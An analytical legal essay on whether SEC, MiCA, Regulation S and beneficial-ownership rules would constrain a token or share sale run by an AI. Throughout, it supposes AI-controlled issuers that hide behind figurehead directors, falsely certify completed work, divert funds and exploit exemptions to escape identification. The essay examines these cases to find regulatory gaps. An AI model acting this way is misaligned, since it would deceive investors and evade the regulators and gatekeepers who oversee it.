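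When an AI sells a token, it is difficult to identify an issuer. The SEC's interpretation depends on an issuer's promises, and under the 1933 Act only a person can be an issuer. Cohen (2023) argues that most tokens lack an essential feature of a security because they create no legal relationship between the holder and an identifiable person or entity. Cohen mainly discusses tokens traded on markets, but the argument applies even more strongly to an AI seller, since nobody owes the buyers anything.

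A court could accept this argument and find no investment contract, but it seems more likely to look for a human promoter. Howey covers any "contract, transaction or scheme", so buyers do not necessarily need an enforceable contract with the seller. If someone deployed the AI to raise money, a court could treat that person as the promoter and the AI's statements as theirs. This would be much harder if the AI had started the sale without being told to.

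Even if nobody could sue the AI, it would still matter whether its token was a security. If the token were a security, anyone who helped sell it could be breaking section 5. An exchange asked to list it, or a celebrity offered money to promote it, would therefore have a reason to refuse, and both are much easier to find than the AI. The classification would do far less to stop an AI that sold directly from its own wallet to buyers who had found it online.

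If the AI then stopped communicating, buyers would eventually have no reason to expect more work from it, and the token would no longer be subject to an investment contract. The original sale would still have been unlawful, but the buyers might have no one to sue.

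## What do the rules written for tokens ask of an issuer?

US and EU regulators have written rules specifically for token sales, including rules on who must be responsible for a sale. The SEC's Regulation Crypto Assets, proposed on 18 August 2026, would exempt some token sales from registration and let a human sell tokens without a company. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied to ordinary tokens since 30 December 2024, requires a company but, for some offers, doesn't require anyone to name a human.

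### What the SEC proposes

The proposal covers investment contracts for tokens that are not securities in themselves. A share recorded on a blockchain would not qualify, because a share is a security whatever form it takes. The SEC argues that its existing exemptions suit tokens poorly because they often restrict resale or sales to ordinary investors, while a token may become more valuable as more people hold and use it. The agency also worries that issuers will otherwise sell offshore, where investors may have less protection.

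Davis Polk counts three ways to raise money under the proposal, since the larger "fundraising exemption" has two tiers:

| | Startup exemption | Fundraising, Tier 1 | Fundraising, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most an issuer can raise | $5 million over four years | $20 million in 12 months | $75 million in 12 months |
| Financial statements | None | Necessary, without an audit | Necessary, with an audit |
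| Later disclosure | Yearly updates on a website | Reports to the SEC | Reports to the SEC |

The startup exemption requires very little of an issuer. The issuer publishes a description of the project on a free website and files a short notice, Form NOR, on EDGAR. It can then start selling without waiting for SEC review or approval. It may advertise, and it may sell any amount to anyone. If the description changes materially, the issuer must update it within 30 days of the end of the year. Within four years it must also file Form TR to report whether it has done what it promised.

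Sullivan & Cromwell point out that buyers could also resell freely unless a contract restricts it. The teacher who can put only $3,000 a year into crowdfunding could put all their savings into one of these tokens. The issuer would not need a portal or have to wait 21 days before selling.

A careless issuer could break two of the exemption's conditions. The exemption applies only after the filing, so an AI that promoted its token a day early might have made an unlawful offer. Tokens that the issuer gives people for their work also count toward the $5 million limit, so if it paid programmers and promoters $600,000 in tokens, it could sell only $4.4 million for cash.

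### "An entity, an individual, or a group"

Proposed Rule 200(b)(2) would let an entity, an individual, or several individuals or entities acting together use the startup exemption as the issuer. The SEC explains that early-stage developers may not have consulted a lawyer or had the money to form a company. According to a comment letter it quotes, many blockchain projects start in "garages, home offices, and kitchen tables".

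The rule therefore doesn't require the issuer to be a company, but it still requires a person. The SEC asks whether it should limit the exemption to entities and describes this as "excluding natural persons", so by "individual" it evidently means a human being. An AI by itself is not a human being, and it is hard to see it as an entity either.

Every member of a group, or someone authorised to act for that member, would have to sign both forms and make the certifications in them. The members would be responsible "individually and collectively" for meeting the conditions. The SEC bases its idea of a group on the rules for reporting large shareholdings, under which people can form a group by acting together, without any express agreement.

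This could help buyers in the figurehead case. Suppose an engineer sets up an AI to launch a token and a friend signs Form NOR as the only issuer. If the two acted together, they were probably a group, and the engineer should have signed too. The sale would then fail a condition of the exemption, and buyers could argue they were owed their money back. But a figurehead and an AI that nobody else directs would not be a group, because a group needs at least two persons.

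Form NOR would require the issuer to certify that it intends to do the promised work within four years. This fits an AI-controlled issuer poorly, because a figurehead might sign in good faith while the AI planned to spend the money on something else. The SEC asks whether the issuer should instead certify only that it knows about the time limit. That would be easier to check, but a figurehead could truthfully sign it without knowing the AI's plans.

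### A signature before the money

The startup exemption has fewer conditions than Rule 506 in most respects, but it would be harder to use without a human because the issuer would have to file Form NOR before any sale to qualify. An issuer using Rule 506 is supposed to file Form D after its first sale, but keeps its exemption even if it never does.

A first-time EDGAR filer must submit a notarised Form ID, and the proposal keeps that requirement. A person would therefore have to appear before a notary before the issuer could lawfully take any money. A memberless LLC would count as an entity, but it would still need a human with authority to act for it at this stage.

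The notary check would establish who filed the notice, but the document investors read would be on the issuer's own website. The SEC asks how investors could later prove what the issuer had told them when they bought, and whether issuers should keep old versions online. These questions matter more when software runs the website, because a program could rewrite the text every hour or show different text to different visitors.

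The exemption is also available only once to an issuer and its affiliates for the same token or a "substantially similar" one, so an issuer could not raise another $5 million by renaming a token that works identically. An AI that controlled several companies could still launch a different kind of token through each. If the tokens were similar, investigators would have to discover that the same AI controlled the companies, and then show that this made them affiliates.

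### American ties

The fundraising exemption is for larger sales and has stricter conditions. Sullivan & Cromwell describe it as largely modelled on Regulation A. It would limit how much individuals can invest. Most of the issuer's executive officers or directors would have to be US citizens or residents, more than half of its assets would have to be in the United States, and it would have to run its business mainly from there.

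A company whose only director was a figurehead living in Ohio would pass the test on management, because all of its directors would be US residents. An AI has no citizenship or residence, and the test would ignore it. The test on assets could be harder to apply. If a company owned little besides $3 million in cryptocurrency, it would be unclear which country its assets were in.

The startup exemption has no such conditions. A lone developer in another country could apparently use it to sell to Americans, although a US court might struggle to make that developer pay. The SEC asks whether the exemption should require the same American ties or a US principal place of business. It also asks whether an issuer without an office should have to give the address of an agent who can receive legal papers.

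The SEC also asks about groups that cannot state where they were formed, and mentions decentralised unincorporated nonprofit associations, which Wyoming recognises. If the SEC relaxed the requirement to state a place of formation, unusual organisations would find the exemption easier to use, but the SEC would still have to decide who could sign for them.

### Leaving securities law by filing a form

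The proposal also contains a safe harbour for issuers that have finished their promised work. An issuer would certify this on Form TR, and the SEC would then treat the token as no longer subject to an investment contract. Any issuer of an eligible token could use the safe harbour, even without having used one of the new exemptions. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026), a law firm's summary, the safe harbour would take effect on filing, without staff review. It would bind the SEC only if the issuer had actually met the conditions, and private plaintiffs and state regulators could still argue that a security exists.

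This would make it easier for founders to leave an AI in charge. For example, the two founders who built an AI investment manager could file Form TR as soon as they finished it. The private right to sue might matter most to people who bought the token afterwards, if they could find a defendant able to pay damages.

Croke Fairchild notes that the proposal would also override state registration requirements for the offerings and for later trading. State examiners can reject an unlisted or Tier 1 Regulation A offering, but they could not reject these offerings beforehand.

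### The comment file

The SEC accepted comments until 20 October. Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas* reported that states and watchdog groups called the plan dangerous and asked the agency to withdraw it. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that the exemptions and the safe harbour would weaken protection for ordinary investors, according to EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With Trading Clarifications* (2026).

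Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith, also asked the SEC to rescind the proposal. In letters dated 24 November, they warned of preferential treatment for crypto businesses and also criticized a separate exemption for trading platforms (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

Industry groups mostly supported the plan. The Blockchain Association's *Statement on SEC’s Release of Reg Crypto* (2026) called it "an important step", and Law360 reported that the industry wanted exempt issuers to be able to raise more. Before the proposal, though, the venture capital firm a16z had told the SEC that caps were necessary, partly because insiders might otherwise use an exemption to cash out instead of financing their projects.

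Ripple asked for clearer guidance on when exchanges may rely on an issuer's Form TR, as EconoTimes reported. If exchanges could rely on the form without checking it, an AI-controlled issuer that falsely certified its work as complete could get its token traded more easily. Exchanges would act as gatekeepers if they had to make their own enquiries.

The critics have a good case against the startup exemption, because it removes the portal, the auditor and the limits on investors, which are the main protections that crowdfunding investors have. The SEC replies that the $5 million cap, the four-year limit and the rules against fraud make up for this. But the rules against fraud help mainly when investors can find the issuer and the issuer still has the money.

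The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December. EconoTimes reported in October that the agency had set no date for a decision. The SEC's comment file lists staff meetings in early November with Andreas Park, a finance professor who had commented on the proposal, so work on it was continuing then.

A statute would be harder for a later SEC to undo. The version of the Clarity Act introduced in the House would exempt some token sales if the issuer intended its blockchain to mature, generally within four years. The Senate failed to advance the bill in a procedural vote on 15 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) called the vote a major setback for the crypto industry. The bill does not appear to have become law since.

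### MiCA's legal-person condition

MiCA covers most tokens offered to the public in the EU, whether or not they involve an investment contract. This includes meme coins that might escape US securities law because their creators promise nothing. MiCA excludes tokens that count as financial instruments, such as shares in token form, because the EU's ordinary securities laws already cover them.

Article 4 allows only legal persons to offer ordinary tokens to the public. A lone developer could use the SEC's startup exemption in the United States but would have to form a company before selling in the EU. The company does not have to be European, so a Delaware corporation or a Cayman Islands LLC could meet this condition. LoPucki found that a Cayman LLC needed no human managers.

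The offeror must normally also publish a white paper, a document that describes the project, the token, its risks and the people involved. The offeror must notify a national regulator at least 20 working days before publication, but the regulator does not approve the white paper. The white paper must state that it has not been approved.

The white paper must name the members of the offeror's management body, and that body must state that, to the best of its knowledge, the information is fair, clear and not misleading. MiCA defines the management body to include the persons who effectively direct the business. In an AI-controlled company, the AI directs the business but is not a person, so the company could name its figurehead director and argue that the list was complete. The white paper would still be misleading if it presented the director as making the decisions.

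A company with no human managers would have more trouble making the statement. If another company managed it, that company could perhaps make the statement, since MiCA uses the word "persons", not "natural persons". A regulator might well object, but it would have no formal power to refuse approval.

### Which offers escape the condition?

Article 4 contains two sets of exceptions, which affect the legal-person condition differently. The white paper is unnecessary for any of these offers:

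- an offer to fewer than 150 people in each EU country
- an offer that raises no more than €1 million in 12 months
- an offer only to qualified investors, if nobody else can hold the token

The offeror must still be a legal person, act honestly, deal with conflicts of interest and keep its marketing fair. But without a white paper, no management body has to make a statement, and nobody has to publish the managers' names. A company with no humans in it could perhaps make such an offer lawfully, if the law it was formed under allowed it to exist.

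The 150-person exception applies separately in each of the EU's 27 countries, so a company could approach up to 149 people in each, or 4,023 altogether. If one in ten invested $10,000, the company would raise about $4 million. An AI could find and write to 4,023 suitable people far more cheaply than a human team could, but it could not advertise publicly, because the limit applies to everyone who receives the offer, not just those who buy.

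Some other offers are exempt from all of MiCA's rules on ordinary token offerings, and so from the legal-person condition. These include offers of tokens that the offeror gives away, tokens that a blockchain creates automatically to reward the people who maintain it, tokens that holders can use only with a limited network of merchants, and tokens that give access to an existing product or service.

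The last of these exceptions could matter to an AI with a working business. If it sold $100 tokens that each bought 50 hours of a software service already in operation, MiCA would not require it to be a legal person. The buyers would be customers paying in advance, not investors, but the AI would get their money just as early. The exception does not cover a service the AI has yet to build. Any exception in either set also ends if the offeror announces that it will seek to have the token traded on a platform, which many speculative buyers want.

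### When the white paper is wrong

Article 15 makes the offeror liable for losses that token holders suffer because a white paper is incomplete, unclear or misleading. The members of its management and supervisory bodies are liable too. The offeror cannot exclude this liability by contract.

Under Article 15, token holders must present evidence that the white paper was defective and that relying on it affected their decision. Buyers of registered shares in the United States have less to prove, because they usually do not have to show reliance. A token buyer who decided after chatting with the company's AI, and never opened the white paper, would probably have a weak claim under this article, but might have another claim under national law.

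Article 15 does not set out a due diligence defence like the one Auslander and Grant tried and failed to establish in the BarChris case. A figurehead director could therefore be liable even after checking the document carefully, though much would depend on the national court.

Ordinary buyers also have 14 days to withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason, unless the token was already trading on a platform. If the offer has a time limit, a bank or an authorised crypto custodian must hold the money during the offer. An AI that wanted to spend the money at once could avoid this rule by setting no time limit, but it would still have to refund buyers who withdrew.

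### Tokens without an identifiable issuer

MiCA's introductory text says that tokens with no identifiable issuer fall outside its rules on offerings. Bitcoin is the usual example. The text also says that fully decentralised services with no intermediary fall outside MiCA. This text is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

If an AI sold a token with no company or human behind it, someone could argue that the token had no identifiable issuer. The wording of Article 4 gives this some support, because its prohibition applies to a "person". On this reading, fewer rules would apply to such a sale than to one with more accountability.

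A regulator would probably look first for whoever had deployed the AI. If a human had set it up to sell tokens, the regulator could treat that human as the offeror. Article 4 requires an offeror to be a legal person, so the human would have broken it by selling without a company, and the regulator would not have to prove that any statement was false. This approach does not work if nobody deployed the AI to sell tokens.

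MiCA's exemption for decentralised services seems a poor fit for a single AI that runs an exchange, because the AI would act as an intermediary, standing between buyers and sellers and deciding how to treat them. But MiCA does not specify whether an intermediary has to be a person, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

### Stricter rules for stablecoins

Stablecoins are tokens designed to keep a steady value. MiCA requires much more of their issuers than of other token sellers. Only a bank or an authorised electronic money institution may issue a token that tracks a single official currency. The issuer of a token that tracks several currencies, or other assets, generally must be established in the EU and authorised by a regulator. Such an issuer doesn't need authorisation if the total value of its tokens averages no more than €5 million, but it still needs a white paper.

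Regulators must be satisfied that the managers of an authorised issuer have a good reputation and enough knowledge and time for the job. A figurehead who could not explain the business would be at much greater risk of being found out here than in an ordinary token sale, where nobody has to interview the director. An authorised issuer must also keep at least €350,000 in capital, or more if it is large.

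Stablecoins would be a poor way to finance a business. Their holders can ask for their money back, and the issuer must generally keep safe assets to repay them, so it cannot spend the proceeds on software or computing power.

### Enforcement after the transition

Existing exchanges, custodians and other crypto service providers could continue under older national rules until 1 July 2026 at the latest. They now need authorisation under MiCA. The transition did not give new token sellers extra time, because the rules on offers had applied in full since the end of 2024.

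The end of the transition affects an AI-controlled issuer mainly through the platforms. An authorised platform that lists a token on its own initiative must supply a white paper if none exists, and it is liable for the paper's contents, so it has a strong reason to refuse a token whose seller it cannot identify. Platforms have until the end of 2027 to ensure that tokens they listed before the rules applied have white papers.

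National regulators can suspend an offer for up to 30 working days at a time or prohibit it. For breaches of the rules on offers, national law must allow fines of at least €700,000 for a human, and at least €5 million or 3 percent of annual turnover for a company. Fines have little effect on a seller that nobody can find, but as a last resort regulators can have a website blocked or its domain name deleted. This requires an internet company's cooperation, not the seller's, so it could slow an AI down even in the no-person case, although the AI could open another website.

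### Selling $4 million of tokens

The startup exemption, if the SEC adopted it as proposed, would be the easiest public route for the company that wants $4 million, though the company would have to sell a token instead of shares. Once it had access to EDGAR, the company could publish its description, file Form NOR and start selling on the same day. It would not need an auditor, underwriter or portal, and it could sell $40 of tokens to each of 100,000 people or $400,000 of tokens to each of ten.

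In the EU, $4 million is well above the €1 million exception, so a public sale would require a white paper. The 20 working days take about four weeks, which would leave the company roughly one of its two months for the sale. MiCA does not require audited accounts and sets no limit on what an ordinary buyer may spend.

| | SEC startup exemption, as proposed | MiCA, ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Can a human sell without a company? | Yes | Generally not |
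| Can a company sell without naming a human? | No, because someone must sign and pass the EDGAR check first | Possibly, if the offer needs no white paper |
| Does a regulator approve the sale? | No | No |
| Limit on the amount | $5 million over four years | None for an offer with a white paper |

Accountable founders could use either regime, and so could a figurehead director. The figurehead would probably face fewer questions than in a Tier 2 Regulation A offering or a crowdfunding sale of this size, because neither token regime requires an auditor or a portal for this sale. In the United States, the figurehead could even be the issuer, but would then have no company to protect their own property from the buyers' claims. An LLC costs so little to form that few figureheads would choose to go without one.

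In the no-person case, the AI could not use the startup exemption, because it is neither an individual nor an entity and could not meet the notarization requirement. If its promises made the sale an investment contract, the sale would be unlawful. In the EU, the same sale would either violate Article 4 or fall outside it because there would be no identifiable issuer. Either way, buyers would be little better off unless a regulator could trace the AI to someone with money.

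## What changes when the offering is made outside the United States?

Section 5 of the 1933 Act covers only offers and sales in the United States. A company that sells only to buyers abroad therefore needs neither registration nor an exemption, whether it sells shares, notes or tokens. The SEC's *Regulation S*, adopted in 1990, sets out when an offer counts as foreign. Regulation S does not affect the rules against fraud, and the laws of the buyers' own countries still apply.

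### Two basic conditions

The sale must be an "offshore transaction". The seller may not make the offer to anyone in the United States, and the buyer must be abroad when ordering, or the seller must reasonably believe that the buyer is abroad. Eligibility depends mostly on location and residence rather than citizenship, so an American who lives in Paris can usually buy, but a French tourist cannot accept an offer received during a visit to New York. An offer aimed at an identifiable group of US citizens abroad, such as soldiers, does not qualify.

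The seller must also avoid "directed selling efforts", which eCFR's *§ 230.902 Definitions* describes as activity that could reasonably be expected to condition the US market for the securities. The standard example is an advertisement in a magazine with a large US readership. An AI that promoted its offering on every social network it could find would probably break this condition.

A company may sell to Americans under Rule 506 while it makes an offering abroad. If it advertises the US part publicly, as Rule 506(c) allows, the advertisements may also increase interest in the foreign part. The law firm SP Legal Advisors (2026) lists how selling efforts are treated in such combined offerings as an unsettled question.

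### The three categories

Regulation S also tries to stop securities from flowing straight back to the United States. In 1995 the SEC described the aim as having them "come to rest offshore". The restrictions depend on how likely a return is:

| Category | Main securities covered | Period without sales to US persons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Securities of foreign issuers with no substantial US market; foreign issuers' offerings to residents of a single foreign country | None |
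| 2 | Shares of foreign companies that report to the SEC; debt of any reporting company; debt of other foreign companies | 40 days |
| 3 | Everything else, including nearly all shares of US companies | 40 days for debt; one year for shares, or six months if the company reports to the SEC |

A foreign company's shares have a substantial US market if more trading happens in the United States than anywhere else, or if US markets account for at least 20 percent of trading and no other country accounts for 55 percent or more. Shares in a new Cayman Islands company have not traded anywhere, so they normally fall into Category 1.

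A US company that sells shares abroad must meet many more requirements. Each buyer must certify that it is not a US person, a term that mainly covers US residents and companies formed under US law. The buyer must also agree to resell only as the rules allow. The shares must carry a warning about these limits, and the company must refuse to record any transfer that breaks them. Software could enforce these limits well, since a token's code can reject a transfer to an unapproved wallet.

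The SEC adopted these strict rules in 1998 in response to fraud and manipulation, particularly involving companies with little capital, according to GAO's *SEC*, a report by the audit office of the U.S. Congress. The SEC had proposed a two-year period but settled on one year. It did not apply the stricter rules to foreign companies' shares because it wanted to avoid interfering unduly with those companies' usual practices (Federal Register, 1998).

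An AI could therefore gain a lot by choosing a foreign company as the issuer. A company chartered abroad counts as foreign unless US residents hold more than half of its votes and it has another significant US tie, such as having mostly US directors or being managed mainly from the United States. If foreign holders had most of the votes, an AI on servers in Virginia could run a Cayman company without making it a US issuer. However, Regulation S, like Regulation D, does not protect a scheme to evade registration, so a US business that acquired a Cayman parent a week before selling shares might have trouble showing that it had another reason for doing so.

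### No form and no name

Regulation S requires no filing before or after the sale. The certifications and warnings stay with the company and its buyers, and the SEC confirmed in April 2026 that this information is "not publicly filed with the Commission". No US official sees a director's name, and nobody has to pass the EDGAR identity check.

The SEC estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that about 1,103 foreign issuers rely on Regulation S each year and that each spends five hours on the paperwork. Outside professionals do a quarter of this work at $600 an hour, costing each issuer $750. The estimate shows that complying with the US rule itself takes little work, though it leaves out US issuers and the cost of complying with foreign law.

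### Keeping US buyers out

Anyone in the United States can open a foreign website, so an online seller has to show that its offer was not meant for people there. The main guidance is the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998), and the law journal Insights (April 2025) still set out its tests.

For a foreign issuer, the SEC generally accepts a combination of two measures:

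- a prominent notice that the offer is not open to people in the United States, on the same screen as the offer or one that visitors must see first
- procedures reasonably designed to prevent sales to US persons, such as asking for an address or telephone number before the sale

A US issuer must put the offer behind a password and give the password only to people who have shown that they are not US persons. A notice that excludes places where the offer "would or could be illegal" is not enough.

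If a buyer lies and gets past adequate checks, the SEC does not treat the offer as a US one. But the seller must look into warning signs, such as a payment from a US bank or a US taxpayer number, and might ask for a passport. A seller that takes only cryptocurrency would lose one of the most useful signs, the bank's name, and might need stronger checks at the start.

The guidance treats email differently from a website. Someone who sends an offer by email must work out which recipients are in the United States. An AI that discusses an investment with whoever writes to it seems more like an email sender than a website, because it addresses one person at a time. The safest approach would be for the AI to find out where each person is before mentioning the offer.

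### What Block.one got wrong

The SEC penalised Block.one, a Cayman company, over its unregistered token sale, although the company had tried to exclude Americans. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Block.one* (2019), the company blocked US internet addresses from the page where it sold tokens. Its purchase agreement also prohibited US persons from buying and declared any such purchase void.

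The SEC found that Block.one never checked whether buyers were US persons and that some Americans bought directly from the website. It also faulted the company for promoting itself at US conferences, advertising its software on a billboard in Times Square a month before the sale, and doing nothing to stop immediate resale to Americans. The sale opened on 26 June 2017, and the tokens were trading on online platforms by 1 July.

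Because Block.one settled without admitting the findings, no court decided which of these faults mattered most. Location blocking probably had some value, since the 1998 guidance mentions it as one possible method. But anyone can disguise their location with cheap software, and a contract clause that nobody checks adds little. Telegram was also a foreign issuer, and the likelihood of resales to the US public counted against it too.

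The SEC has had less success against individuals abroad. It sued Richard Heart, a US citizen living in Finland, alleging that he raised more than $1 billion through unregistered crypto offerings and defrauded investors of $12.1 million. In February 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the case because the alleged conduct lacked ties to the United States, Reuters reported. Heart's online appearances at American conferences were not enough to establish those ties, according to ForkLog's *Court Dismisses SEC Lawsuit Against HEX Founder*, and the court did not decide whether the tokens were securities. The SEC then told the court it would not file an amended complaint, according to The Block's *HEX founder Richard Heart declares 'SEC lost and crypto won'*.

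By contrast, a Texas court held that US law applied to Ian Balina, an online crypto promoter, even though he was abroad when he promoted and resold tokens from Sparkster, a Cayman company. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group that criticises the SEC's approach, says the agency relied on his use of US-based social media and on a handful of US residents in his investment pool. The SEC dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

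These cases suggest that a seller that does real marketing in the United States is at risk under US securities law, but that one with only an online audience there may not be. If an AI ran the sale, the SEC would have to rely on the company's contacts with the United States, the location of the buyers or the people who deployed the AI.

### Morrison and the reach of fraud claims

The territorial limit on fraud claims comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The bank had allegedly overstated the value of a mortgage company it owned in Florida. Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, arguing that much of the deception had happened in Florida.

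Until then, courts had asked whether substantial conduct or effects had occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that the main US provision against securities fraud covers only securities listed on a US exchange and other securities bought or sold in the United States. The Australians lost because the securities they bought fell into neither category.

In response, the U.S. Congress added section 929P(b) to the Dodd-Frank Act a few weeks later. In fraud cases that the SEC or the Justice Department brings, it gives courts jurisdiction in two situations:

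- Someone took significant steps towards the fraud in the United States, even if the sale took place abroad and all the buyers were foreign.
- Conduct abroad had a foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States.

The provision is awkwardly drafted because *Morrison* treated the law's reach abroad as a question of what the law prohibits, while Congress wrote about which cases courts may hear. The news site Forkast says only that the provision "seems to suggest" that the SEC has authority abroad. In *SEC v. Scoville* (2019), a federal appeals court concluded that Congress had meant to restore the older test for government cases, which seems right, since the provision would otherwise do almost nothing. The provision does not extend the reach of section 5, and private investors remain bound by *Morrison*.

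Suppose a Cayman company sells shares to people in Brazil, and the AI that runs it writes a false prospectus on a server in Virginia. The Brazilian buyers probably could not sue for fraud under US securities law. The SEC might be able to sue if a court regarded the drafting as a significant step taken in the United States. Courts have usually looked at where people worked, so whether an AI's work on a US server counts would be a new question.

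A seller also gains little by claiming to be based in no country. In *Williams v. Binance* (2024), US customers sued a crypto exchange that denied having a headquarters anywhere. The appeals court let the case proceed, partly because the customers had plausibly alleged that their trades became binding on servers in the United States. A company run by an AI on rented US servers could face the same argument if its sales became binding there.

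### Three places to issue from

The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands (BVI) are common domiciles for investment funds and token issuers. Singapore is another, but it imposes more requirements.

| | Cayman Islands | British Virgin Islands | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for a public offer of shares to locals | An unlisted exempted company, the usual type for foreign business, may not make such an offer | Rules exist on paper but do not appear to be in force | Necessary, unless an exemption applies |
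| Registration to sell a company's own new tokens | Necessary for a public sale | Generally not necessary | Depends on the token and the activity |
| Can a company be the only director? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local resident director | Not necessary | Not necessary | At least one |

The Cayman and BVI rules for ordinary companies leave the protection of foreign buyers mainly to the buyers' own governments, but funds face closer supervision. Directors of regulated Cayman mutual funds must register with the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority or hold a licence from it, though a company can hold a licence. A BVI private or professional fund that is a company needs at least two directors, one of them human. An AI would therefore find it harder to pool money for trading than to raise money for a software business.

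Cayman law also provides for foundation companies, which are close to Bayern's memberless LLC. A foundation company can continue without members if its constitution allows this and it has a supervisor to oversee its directors. Token projects often use one, sometimes with a BVI subsidiary that sells the tokens. The foundation company's secretary must be a person or firm with a Cayman licence to manage companies, so the company always involves an outsider who could lose that licence. A foundation company cannot pay dividends to members, so it would suit a sale of tokens or notes better than a sale of shares.

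In Singapore, every company director must be a human aged 18 or over, and at least one must ordinarily live there. A figurehead could serve as the resident director, but would be subject to the local courts. Since 30 June 2025, businesses in Singapore that provide certain token services only to customers abroad have needed a licence, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore has said it will generally not grant. The rule mainly concerns intermediaries, but it shows that a financial centre can restrict businesses that would otherwise escape both its own rules and those of the buyers' countries.

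### The law where the buyers live

A Cayman company that sells to investors in Germany has to comply with the rules that apply there. For tokens, MiCA often applies. For shares, the EU generally requires a prospectus approved by a national regulator, but small offerings are exempt. Since June 2026, the limit for this exemption has been €12 million over 12 months, or €5 million in countries that chose the lower figure. A $4 million offering is below both limits, though a country may still require a shorter national document.

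The United Kingdom also allows public offers of up to £5 million without a prospectus. But a business without a British financial licence generally may not invite people there to invest unless a suitable licensed firm approves the invitation. That firm is a gatekeeper, much like a crowdfunding portal, and must confirm that the invitation is fair and not misleading. Exemptions cover some wealthy and experienced investors. Otherwise, making an unapproved invitation is a crime, and a buyer can usually cancel the purchase and recover the money.

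One of Singapore's exemptions covers offers to no more than 50 people in 12 months. People who decline an offer still count toward the limit. To raise $4 million from investments of $100,000, a company would need 40 of the 50 to accept. It could approach more people under a separate exemption for accredited investors, whom Singapore defines by its own tests of wealth and income.

An AI could keep track of such rules in 30 countries, but it would still have to follow each one, and sending one email to the wrong list could break several at once. Carlton Fields, a US law firm, warned in 2020 that many token sellers wrongly believed that selling only to foreigners put them beyond US law. It seems just as easy to make the opposite mistake of satisfying US law and forgetting other countries' laws.

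### Raising the $4 million abroad

The company that wants $4 million within two months could meet the deadline under Regulation S, because it would not have to prepare a US filing or wait for SEC staff to review it. If it were a US company selling shares, its buyers could not resell them to US persons for a year unless the resale was registered or exempt, so they might want a lower price. A new foreign company would avoid that restriction but would have no track record to show investors.

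Accountable founders could make an offering outside the United States, though they might find US investors easier to persuade than strangers abroad. A figurehead director would face no US identity check. In the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, the director could be another company, which would leave foreign buyers with no human signature to rely on. Buyers who discovered a fraud might have to sue the company in a Caribbean court, under unfamiliar law, after it had already spent their money.

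If no person is involved, a memberless LLC formed in a US state could try to sell notes abroad. Regulation S would require warnings and a 40-day delay before sales to US persons, but it would not require a human officer. An AI without a company would not need Regulation S if it sold only abroad. The laws of its buyers' countries would still apply, though, and many of those laws are designed for sellers that a regulator can write to.

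Cayman and British Virgin Islands companies need a registered office or agent from a licensed local provider, and this private business might scrutinize them more closely than anyone else does. It has to identify its client before it will act, and it mainly examines the people behind the company, whereas the SEC would have examined the offering.

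## Do ownership registers and company agents reveal who is in control?

Like an offshore company's local agent, banks and company registries in many countries have to identify a company's beneficial owner, the human who in the end owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation defines a beneficial owner as "any natural person who ultimately owns or controls" a legal entity, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). The US bad-actor rules use a broader definition, under which a company can also be a beneficial owner.

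Governments wrote these rules to combat money laundering, bribery and tax evasion, not to protect investors. Investigators often trace money to a shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business, and can then trace it no further. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a plane full of North Korean weapons that stopped in Bangkok in 2009. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, but no information was available on who controlled the company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards in this area, expects countries to make sure their authorities can identify the humans behind any company.

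### When no human fits the definition

UK law calls a beneficial owner a "person with significant control". Such a person may hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way, according to *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) by Companies House, the UK's company registry. An AI that instructs a company's only director influences key decisions, but the company cannot enter it on the register because the entry must name a human or, in some cases, another legal entity.

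What the company enters instead depends mostly on who holds its shares:

- If the figurehead director owns all the shares, the register names the director as the owner. The entry is true, but it gives a false impression of who makes the decisions.
- If ten investors hold 10 percent each, no investor reaches the threshold.
- If the shares belong to a memberless LLC, the chain of owners ends without a human.

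A UK company that finds nobody who qualifies need only state that it has no person with significant control. Under rules that the European Union (2024) adopted, an EU company that cannot identify a beneficial owner will also have to explain why and give details of its senior managers. These managers do not become beneficial owners as a result, according to Lexgo's *New UBO rules come into force*. Under the older EU rules they did, so a bank that looks up the company will now see that nobody found an owner. But startups with many small investors will file the same statement, so it is only a weak warning sign.

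The rules on nominees have a similar gap. The US Corporate Transparency Act does not treat someone as a beneficial owner if they act as a nominee "on behalf of another individual". A director who follows an AI's instructions does not act for another individual, so on a literal reading the exclusion would not apply, and the director would count as someone who really controls the company. The FATF likewise defines the person behind a nominee as an individual or a legal person.

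The gap is smaller if a human deployed the AI and can still change its instructions or switch it off. That human probably controls the company indirectly and should be on the register. The definitions fail completely only when no human directs the AI, but a human who does direct it can stay hidden by not reporting.

### Ownership registers in the United States, Britain and the EU

The United States has largely abandoned its register. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, led to a rule that required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The rule took effect in January 2024, but court challenges interrupted it, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and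 Barganz, puts the number of companies still covered at about 20,000. All are foreign companies registered to do business in a US state.

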